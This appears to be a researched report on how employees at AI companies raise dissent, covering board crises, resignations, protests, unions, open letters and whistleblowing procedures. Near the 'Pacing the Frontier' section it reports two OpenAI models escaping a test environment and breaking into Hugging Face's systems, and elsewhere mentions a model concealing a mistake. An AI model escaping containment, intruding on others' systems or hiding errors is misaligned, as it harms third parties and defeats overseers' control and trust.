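On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned. The board made Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her within days with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming platform Twitch. The board gave staff few reasons. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, concludes that the directors failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go.

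Both sides appealed to the mission. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with it. Sutskever disagreed with her at the time, although he had helped remove Altman. Strong commitment to the mission was not enough to determine what a loyal person should do, because the two sides disagreed about whether achieving it required the company.

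### The staff letter

Employees then threatened to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They told the board in a letter that it "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", according to Silicon Republic (2023). The number of signatures rose quickly, from reports of up to 500 among 770 employees, relayed by Gulf News, to 599 in Silicon Republic's count. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of the 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories made up 97% of the staff and included Murati and Sutskever.

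Wccftech reports that some employees felt pressured to sign, though it doesn't say how many. Because the list was public, colleagues could see who hadn't signed. Asch's participants faced a similar problem when everyone before them had answered aloud. Sutskever, the best-known person who had opposed Altman, also signed, much as the ally in Asch's experiment switched to the majority. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

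Even without pressure, employees also had strong reasons to sign. The dismissal threatened a sale of their shares and the value of their equity. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that trade in the company's shares stopped after the news, though they had recently been on offer at a valuation above $100 billion. Some employees used the letter to bargain. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* cites one who told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. A former employee called the threat to leave a bluff.

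Many others probably meant what they signed. The board had suddenly removed a well-known leader and barely explained why, so employees could reasonably think it had acted badly. Business Insider's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* recounts staff cancelling Thanksgiving plans and meeting in backyards to organise, which suggests commitment. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) argued that most employees preferred working at a conventional start-up, whose success would also make their shares worth millions.

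The number of signatures doesn't show how many employees had each motive. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that when people act only after enough others have, the same crowd can form from very different private opinions. Suppose that 300 of OpenAI's 770 employees would have signed regardless of what others did, another 250 once they saw 300 names, and 200 more once they saw 550. With these invented numbers, the letter would have reached 750 signatures, almost exactly the observed total, although fewer than half of the staff would have signed on their own. An anonymous vote would have been a better guide to what employees thought.

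The letter was itself an act of dissent, because the staff openly defied the board, which had formal authority over the company. But they did so together, with the backing of executives and investors, so the letter provides little evidence about whether one of them could have opposed Altman alone.

### The return of Altman and the outside review

Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the old board left. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the events for OpenAI, examining more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review, but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's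 finances. It also found that the board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

Toner gave a different account on a podcast in May 2024, saying that employees feared opposing Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied by citing the review's finding on safety and the more than 95% of employees who had asked for Altman's return. The signatures don't disprove Toner's claim, since frightened employees might also have signed, but her claim remains an allegation.

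The episode set a discouraging example for employees. Senior staff took a complaint to the board, which had the power to act and did. Within a week, both Sutskever and Murati had signed a letter opposing the decision, and Toner and McCauley soon lost their board seats. But the complaint was largely about a leader's honesty, the people who made it had not checked parts of it, and the board explained its decision badly. A well-documented concern about a particular model might have fared better.

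### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff did understand the risks, he wrote, but were locked in a race to get there first because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly. He was rejecting the four-step argument, which Anthropic had used more than any other company.

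He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. According to Hindustan Times, he also rejected the label "whistleblower" because he felt he was only saying publicly what AI researchers discuss in private. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press and voice their fears privately. It is unclear whether he first pressed his objection with Anthropic's leaders.

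Anthropic gave no immediate comment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. According to NewsBricks' *Anthropic CEO backs AI safety, urges industry to slow down*, Amodei described Coxon as worried about the industry's direction, not about Anthropic in particular. This fits Coxon's interview with Axios but not his first post, which named both companies. Amodei also called for slower progress in AI capabilities, but warned that slowing too much could hand the lead to less responsible organisations or governments. He could thus accept Coxon's view of the danger while still making the argument that had led Coxon to leave.

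Two current employees agreed with Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger believed the company was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. He said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

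Coxon's criticism grew sharper after he left. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that he told the New York City Council on 5 October that the companies "run on a startup mindset". Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that he called them extremely reckless. These remarks are compatible with what he told Axios if he considers the race itself reckless, but they add no evidence of a specific breach.

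Both his critics and his supporters can point to his finances. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, which makes his sincerity easier to believe. He kept his OpenAI shares, and at Stanford University on 9 November he called them "blood money" but said that he liked money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that days later he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

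At Stanford, Coxon also doubted whether leaving had been right. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he was not convinced he would have had less impact by staying to do safety research. Hirschman described this dilemma. Coxon also claimed that AI companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of employees. If he is right, executives talk about slowing down because employees might leave, but they have not yet acted on it.

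### Do missions attract people who object?

Defenders of these companies can argue that a mission produces more dissent, because it attracts people who care enough to object. Packer's findings support this, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Current employees also seem unusually willing to criticize in public. At most companies, it would be surprising for a senior scientist to agree publicly that the company's product might kill everyone. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees across frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development.

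Nobody seems to have counted such criticism across industries, so it is hard to establish whether it is more common at these companies than elsewhere. Large staff petitions also occur at companies without a comparable mission. In 2019, more than 8,700 Amazon employees publicly signed a letter urging the company to do more about climate change. The ease with which skilled staff can find another job may explain both cases better than a mission does.

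In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter about their inability to voice concerns. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Two years later, Hubinger and Marks, who both led teams at Anthropic, posted under their own names. Their posts are evidence that senior Anthropic staff can speak frankly about extinction, but they are much weaker evidence about junior staff or about OpenAI. The disputed dismissals of OpenAI researchers that became public in October 2026 suggest that staff there may be less free to speak.

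Agreeing with Coxon was also a mild test of Anthropic's tolerance of dissent. Amodei had warned of AI's dangers for years, so an employee who repeats the warning supports the company's stated reason for existing. Hubinger said there was no plan, which a company spokesperson probably wouldn't say, but he also praised the company's efforts. It would be a harder test if an employee argued that a particular model should not have gone on sale, or that Anthropic is no more careful than OpenAI. That would contradict the third step of the argument, which the case for staying in the race depends on.

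## Open discussion forums and how companies restrict them

An employee who thinks she is the only one with doubts about a model can learn that others share them by raising them in an open forum, where colleagues can reply.

Suppose ten engineers each think a model's safety tests were too limited, and each believes the other nine are satisfied. If all ten file confidential reports, the compliance team learns that ten people are worried, but each engineer still thinks she is alone. If one of them posts the concern in a shared channel and the rest reply that they agree, each learns that the others share her doubt and that they know she shares it. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and it makes people more willing to act together.

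An open forum also lets the people best able to judge a technical claim see it. If someone questions a test's results, the colleague who built the test may show within an hour that they misread them, or may add a failure that nobody else had seen. Executives who answer in front of the whole staff find it harder to tell different people different things, and employees can later remind them of what they said.

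The audience also causes most of the problems with open forums. The more people hear a discussion, the more likely one of them is to leak it. Long arguments distract from work, and seeing many people attack one person at once can frighten others into silence. Google faced some of these problems in August 2017, when staff were about to question its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at a town hall about an employee's memo on women's aptitude for technology jobs. *Google CEO Cancels Town Hall on Anti-Diversity Memo* (Abrams, 2017) reports that Pichai cancelled the meeting at the last minute because someone had leaked the questions and websites were naming individual employees. Some staff reported online harassment.

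### Google's forums and Project Maven

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, started an all-hands meeting called TGIF in 1999 so employees could raise concerns with management, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Cancels Weekly All-Hands Meetings Amid Growing Workplace Tensions*. Staff submitted questions through a tool called Dory and voted on them, and leaders usually answered the most popular ones. Employees also argued on internal mailing lists and on Memegen, a site where they post and vote on joke images.

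In 2018, Google staff organised against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (excerpts in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). That April, Google held a debate between supporters and a critic of the contract, and repeated it so that staff in other time zones could watch. About a dozen employees resigned, according to Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven*.

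Google then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The staff did not get everything they wanted, since Google said it would continue other work with the military. Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Even so, Maven is the clearest case of open dissent changing a major decision at a company that builds frontier AI. Press coverage and resignations also put pressure on executives, so the letter and the debate may not have been enough on their own.

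### The restrictions from 2019 onwards

In August 2019, Google issued community guidelines that told staff to avoid disruptive debates about politics or the news. According to HR Dive, a spokeswoman said the company was responding to a year of growing incivility on internal platforms and to employees' requests for clearer rules. Bloomberg Law's *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (2019) reports that Google was also building a tool for flagging posts and assembling a team of moderators.

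Google's guidelines left staff free to "respectfully question and debate the company's activities" (quoted in Morris, 2019, *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates*). They also told staff to speak "with good information" and to avoid false or misleading statements that could undermine trust in Google's products. This wording could reinforce the common belief that employees need solid evidence before they speak.

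In November 2019, Pichai made Google's TGIF meeting monthly and narrowed it to product and business strategy, with separate town halls for workplace issues. He told staff about a "coordinated effort" to share the conversations outside the company after every meeting. According to Fox Business' *Leaks prompt Google CEO to cut down on meetings, leaked email says*, he said this had made it harder to use the meeting for candid conversation. This is a reasonable complaint, because executives who expect to read their words in the press will say less. But the change also gave staff who had leaked nothing fewer chances to question executives.

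Google tightened access to documents as well. That year it reminded staff that some files were "need to know", meaning employees should open them only if their work required it. It also put two employees on leave. According to a Washington Post report republished by NDTV, Google alleged that one had searched for and shared confidential documents after a warning, and that the other had tracked colleagues' calendars. Google dismissed both later that month, and they disputed its reasons. Some employees opposed to the company's growing limits on dissent saw the cut to TGIF as one more obstacle to raising concerns with executives.

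Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had learned from the episode to restrict internal communication. She said it had closed many mailing lists and the internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise. This is one critic's view of Google's motives, and some of the closures may have had commercial reasons. Google closed the public version of the social network, Google+, in 2019 because few people used it and it had security flaws.

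In April 2024, Google replaced Dory with Ask, an AI tool that merges similar questions into summaries. Staff can still see the original questions but can vote only on the summaries. Employees told Business Insider that this softened the questions, which a Google spokesperson denied. *Google now uses AI to moderate staff meetings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) also reports the company's defence that fewer than 1% of employees had asked a question at TGIF in 2023, and that twice as many were now asking and voting.

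The figures suggest that Dory had let a small minority largely set the agenda. But a summary can remove the detail that makes a question hard to avoid. "Why did we launch three days after the safety team asked for a delay?" might become "How do we balance speed and safety?", which an executive can answer without mentioning the launch. One employee thought the wording made no difference, because executives had been dodging questions for years.

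### The protests over Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. In April 2024, employees who opposed it held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, including in an executive's office, and police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees and, soon afterwards, about 20 more. It said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed took part in disruptive activity. The group behind the protest said Google had also dismissed bystanders. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

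An employer can object to people occupying an office without objecting to their opinions, so the dismissals are weak evidence that Google punishes staff for what they say in a meeting. The dismissals could still discourage employees from speaking up, particularly if they believed the claim about bystanders.

### Protest and organising at Google DeepMind

In May 2024, about 200 staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the laboratory to end its military contracts. A DeepMind developer later told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that leaders had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and that staff who raised the matter at town halls "just got non-answers". If that account is right, staff could speak openly but had little reason to expect a result.

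In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000. Google kept the agreement and told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues did not know about the letter because Google had not clearly told staff about the contract.

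A much smaller share of employees signed this letter than signed the one against Maven. The Maven signatories made up about 5% of the staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while 1,000 people are about 0.5% of its current workforce. Fewer employees may object to military work now, or the loss of mailing lists may have made employees harder to reach. Laura Nolan and the DeepMind researcher both thought job cuts had weakened employees' bargaining position.

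DeepMind staff in London turned to trade unions. Members of the Communication Workers Union there voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, though the vote did not cover all staff. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their demands, which include an independent ethics body and each employee's right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Members were also considering "research strikes", in which staff would stop work likely to improve products such as Gemini.

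Talks on voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November 2026, the union and a second union, Unite, asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December, staff were preparing to vote.

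Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

Union recognition would oblige managers to negotiate, which a petition cannot do. But UK law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). A right to refuse certain projects might qualify, because it concerns what an employee has to do at work. A demand that Google cancel a contract or delay a model would be less likely to qualify. Brookings suggested two arrangements that could cover such decisions: a works council (an elected staff body that advises executives) and an employee representative on the board.

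### Limits at Meta, Coinbase and Basecamp

Meta has restricted both what employees may discuss and which questions executives will answer. In December 2022, it barred employees from discussing abortion, gun control, vaccines and other divisive subjects on internal channels. In January 2025, it told staff that executives would skip questions at company meetings if leaked answers might do harm. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained that everything he said leaked, and the following month Meta dismissed about 20 people for leaking. The ban on divisive subjects doesn't prevent employees from questioning a model's safety, but executives could skip those questions because an honest answer about a dangerous model would be embarrassing in the press.

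Two smaller companies restricted political talk with very different results:

| Company | What it restricted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange (September 2020) | Debate and activism at work on political causes unrelated to its mission | About 60 people, or 5% of staff, took a severance offer within two weeks |
| Basecamp, a software maker (April 2021) | Social and political discussion on its internal work platform | About a third of some 57 employees left within days |

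Both companies offered several months' pay to people who left, so the number of departures doesn't measure anger alone. Basecamp's ban also followed a painful internal dispute about a list staff had kept of customers' "funny" names. Many employees thought the founders were shutting down criticism of how they had handled the dispute.

Neither company meant to stop debate about its products, but a leader's dislike of public argument can spread to business matters. In June 2022, some Coinbase employees published an anonymous petition to remove three executives over their performance. The chief executive, Brian Armstrong, replied that staff should criticise in private, that people with no confidence in the leaders should quit, and that the company would fire whoever wrote the petition if it caught them.

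An AI company would also find it harder to separate politics from its products. Whether armies should use its models and whether governments should slow AI development are political questions that also concern the company's own work. If it copied Coinbase's rule on political discussion, employees would have to guess which of these subjects they could still raise.

### Debate and secrecy at OpenAI and Anthropic

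Most of what outsiders know about discussion inside OpenAI and Anthropic comes from interviews, leaks and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, wrote that the company ran entirely on Slack and that he had received only about ten emails. Amodei said in a February 2026 podcast interview that he speaks to all of Anthropic's staff about every two weeks and often answers them in his own Slack channel. These accounts show that staff at both companies have places to argue, but they don't show how often those arguments change a launch.

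When OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement in 2026, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned, according to Nolan's report on Google. Altman apologised for a deal that he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Because customers objected at the same time, it is hard to tell how much the staff achieved. Some OpenAI researchers also criticised the company publicly. Tomek Korbak, whose dismissal in October 2026 is in dispute, had earlier posted that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so, according to the newsletter thezvi.

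Leaders' candid messages to staff also leak. In July 2025, Amodei told staff on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. WIRED obtained and published the message. After such a leak, an executive may explain the next hard decision to fewer people.

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit who may discuss how their models work. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had divided sensitive projects into "tents". While it was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, project members had to check that a colleague was also in the Strawberry tent before discussing it in shared office space. French-Owen described several Slack workspaces at OpenAI with different permissions. Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic also restricted how many people knew about certain advances in training.

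The companies have good reasons for such limits. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. But a rival or a foreign government could learn a great deal from a frank technical discussion, and a company cannot make a leaked training method secret again. A leak could also help less careful developers catch up, so employees who worry about safety have their own reason to support some secrecy.

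Secrecy also harms safety because it leaves fewer people able to check a claim. If only a project's members know how a model works, the people best placed to find a flaw are also those with the largest stake in finishing the project. A specialist outside the project may not know enough to ask the right question, and a member may not be able to ask her for advice without breaking a rule. A company can ease the problem by sharing safety results more widely than designs, or by giving safety staff from other teams access to each project. But safety results can also be sensitive, for instance if they show how to make a model help with hacking.

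### Collective voice across companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and said that competition deterred each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

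The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

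John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Staff at rival companies cannot read each other's Slack channels, so a public list of signatories was one of the few ways to show them how many people elsewhere shared their worry. Jacob Coxon, who also signed, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later.

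The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,386 by October. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, with 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Almost a quarter of these signatories therefore withheld their names, even though the list included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Andrew Trask estimated the share of staff who had signed by the first evening by comparing the list with headcounts on LinkedIn. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces his figures:

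| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough estimates. The headcount for Google seems to cover only DeepMind, but the signatures include people elsewhere at Google, so the true share at DeepMind is probably lower. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the later total of 1,386 represented 8–10% of all staff at frontier labs. That would imply a workforce of only about 14,000 to 17,000, so she may have had a narrower group in mind. By either estimate, most employees did not sign, though some may not have seen the statement or may have disagreed with it.

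Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the effort publicly. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society". The lower share at Google might reflect this cooler response, but the figures are too rough to tell.

The vague wording also helped to attract signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean ordinary security problems or human extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary for broad support. The signatures therefore show that more than a thousand people wanted the option of slowing down, but not how dangerous they thought their own company's next model was.

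Companies welcomed *Pacing the Frontier*, which addressed the government and did not require any company to delay a product. Google had earlier rejected its employees' letter opposing a Pentagon contract that the company wanted. The number of signatures does not explain the different responses, since about 1,000 people had signed the Pentagon letter. Earlier in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees had also signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies later agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose.

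### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The protection covers engineers who use a chat channel to compare salaries or complain that launch deadlines force them to work 80-hour weeks. The law generally doesn't protect supervisors, who may include many team leads. It also doesn't guarantee access to a particular forum. In 2019 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, ruled that employers may usually restrict company email to business use, as long as they don't single out union activity.

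The law may not protect employees who raise a concern about public safety, even when several raise it together. In a 2004 case, employees of a New York nursing home called a state hotline because the building was too hot for the residents. The board decided that the law did not protect the call because the employees had acted for the residents, not over their own working conditions. By the same reasoning, engineers who warn that a model could help hackers might have no protection under this law, although whistleblower statutes may cover some of what they say. The Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were probably protected more by their employers' support for it than by labour law.

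Whether the law protects employees who object depends partly on what they object to and whether they act together. If safety testers jointly object that they have three days to do three weeks' work, the law is more likely to protect them because they are complaining about their own workload as well as the risk to the public. An engineer who posts the same objection alone, without trying to involve colleagues or speak for them, may not be protected.

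## Anonymous reporting lines, step by step

An employee who does not want to raise a doubt in front of her colleagues can report it anonymously through an integrity line. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such lines. The company classifies her report, which largely determines what happens next. Whether she stays anonymous depends mostly on what she writes in the report.

### The origin of OpenAI's line

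OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, which operates around the clock, in April 2024. A month later, the company faced public criticism over exit agreements that barred departing staff from disparaging it. In June, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter complaining that they could not voice concerns and asking for an anonymous way to raise them with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. OpenAI's line already existed, but its reports went to the company's own staff.

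OpenAI published the policy behind the line that October. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), credits OpenAI with being the first frontier AI company to publish such a policy. The three-page document (OpenAI, 2024) assigned dedicated staff to investigate alleged misconduct, including any violation of company policy on AI safety. Objections to launches, research plans and the company's general direction went instead to the teams responsible for those subjects, so an engineer who used the line to object to a launch might have had her objection sent to the people running it.

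On 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced this with a 13-page policy, which appears to be the latest version. It covers employees, interns and contractors, and has separate tracks for misconduct and AI safety concerns.

### A misconduct report at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer discovers that a colleague deliberately left a failed test out of a safety report, against company rules. OpenAI classes intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, along with fraud, harassment and leaks to the media. She can report this to her manager, to one of several company teams or through the Integrity Line. OpenAI then sets out these steps:

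1. **Acknowledge.** The company aims to confirm within two business days that it has received the report.
2. **Assign.** After checking for conflicts of interest, it gives the case to an investigation team, usually from compliance, employee relations or security. It may inform the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.
3. **Find facts.** The investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved.
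4. **Analyse.** The investigator or another suitable team tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
5. **Align.** The investigator discusses the findings with human resources (HR) and others who need to know, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
6. **Close.** The company tells the reporter when it has resolved the matter. Except in extenuating circumstances, it gives her an update within 30 days of the report.
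7. **Check.** For some types of case, it may contact her 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

The 30-day limit applies to an update, so an investigation can run longer. The final check is optional, and OpenAI's examples of concerns that might get one are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace. The engineer who reported a hidden test result might not get one. Even if she did, it could come too early. If OpenAI closed her case on day 30, it would contact her between day 60 and day 75, but a manager who resented the report could wait until her next performance review to retaliate.

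OpenAI defines retaliation broadly enough to include isolating someone or reducing her responsibilities, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need an exception like this, or a poor performer could protect herself from criticism by filing a report, but it also gives a vindictive manager an obvious defence.

The fifth step matters most when the report concerns someone powerful. An investigator who establishes the facts independently may still have to agree on the consequences with management. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest when it assigns a case, but AIWI found no separate escalation process in the policy for misconduct by senior leaders.

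### A safety concern at OpenAI

Now suppose nobody hid anything, but the engineer thinks the tests were too weak to reveal a dangerous ability. OpenAI would class this as an AI safety concern, meaning a good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. The company's examples include inadequate safeguards, new risks from a model's abilities, and gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

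OpenAI would prefer her to raise this in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging such a concern takes a lot of context. She can go to the compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time if she feels uncomfortable or thinks the problem needs more attention. Both routes lead to the compliance team, which manages the line.

The compliance team consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, the review can end there. If not, the team may take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The team does not try to answer the engineer's own question of whether the model is safe enough, and OpenAI states that the review is not a formal investigation.

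This procedure works well when information didn't reach the people who needed it. If the Safety Advisory Group never saw the failed test, the compliance team can make sure it does. But if the group saw the test, considered the engineer's objection and recommended the launch anyway, the compliance team can conclude that the process worked, even if the engineer is right about the danger. OpenAI argues that people can disagree about safety in good faith, so it cannot resolve every concern to the employee's satisfaction. Compliance staff would also be poorly placed to overrule the company's specialists on a technical question.

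| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide with enough information? |
| Who examines it | An investigation team | Compliance staff, with subject experts |
| Formal investigation | Yes, for credible allegations | No |
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as a target | No stated target |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, as a rule | Notice when the review ends |
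| Board committee that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible in some cases | None described |

The lack of a deadline for reviewing safety concerns is a serious gap. If a model goes on sale in two weeks and the review takes three, the engineer gets her answer too late to affect the decision to release it. Compliance staff may well hurry, but she has no deadline to hold them to.

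OpenAI did set deadlines for a related task in September 2026, when *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for investigating and disclosing cases in which models behave in unintended ways. It was published with six reports from the previous six months. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a possible incident to the safety and alignment teams. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, but has no timetable for complex ones. An engineer who sees a model conceal a mistake can use this process, but it is less suited to a complaint that executives knew about the behaviour and launched the model anyway.

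### How intent determines the track

The boundary between OpenAI's two tracks is hard to apply to breaches of its safety framework. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of an AI safety concern, but treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A skipped test could therefore lead to a formal investigation if someone skipped it on purpose, but an informal review if someone forgot it.

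The engineer may know only that the test didn't happen. An investigation is partly meant to find out why, but the compliance team has to choose a track before anyone has gathered the facts. Under the 2024 policy, the question of intent did not arise because OpenAI counted every violation of a company policy on AI safety as misconduct. The 2026 revision gave employees with doubts about a launch a much better way to raise them, but it may have reduced the number of safety breaches that are formally investigated.

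### A noncompliance report at Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy covers only allegations that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reported the policy's release that December and noted that unpublished policies covered other misconduct. AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing without pressure from regulators or a scandal. However, California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel, was due to take effect two weeks later, so regulation may have been part of the reason.

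Under the December version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. Reports about the officer's behaviour went to the company's president. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside firm that supplies reporting systems. The policy addressed employees and directors, but AIWI thought it also seemed to allow reports from research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models.

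Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and published the update in March. Suppose an engineer there finds that a Risk Report omits an alarming result from a test she ran. Under the revised policy, she can first ask informally whether the omission would count as a breach, without triggering an investigation. She can then report it by email or through the outside hotline, but Anthropic guarantees anonymity only inside the hotline tool.

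Asking informally can undermine the engineer's anonymity later. If she asks about the missing result under her own name on Monday and an anonymous report about it arrives on Friday, the officer can easily guess who sent it.

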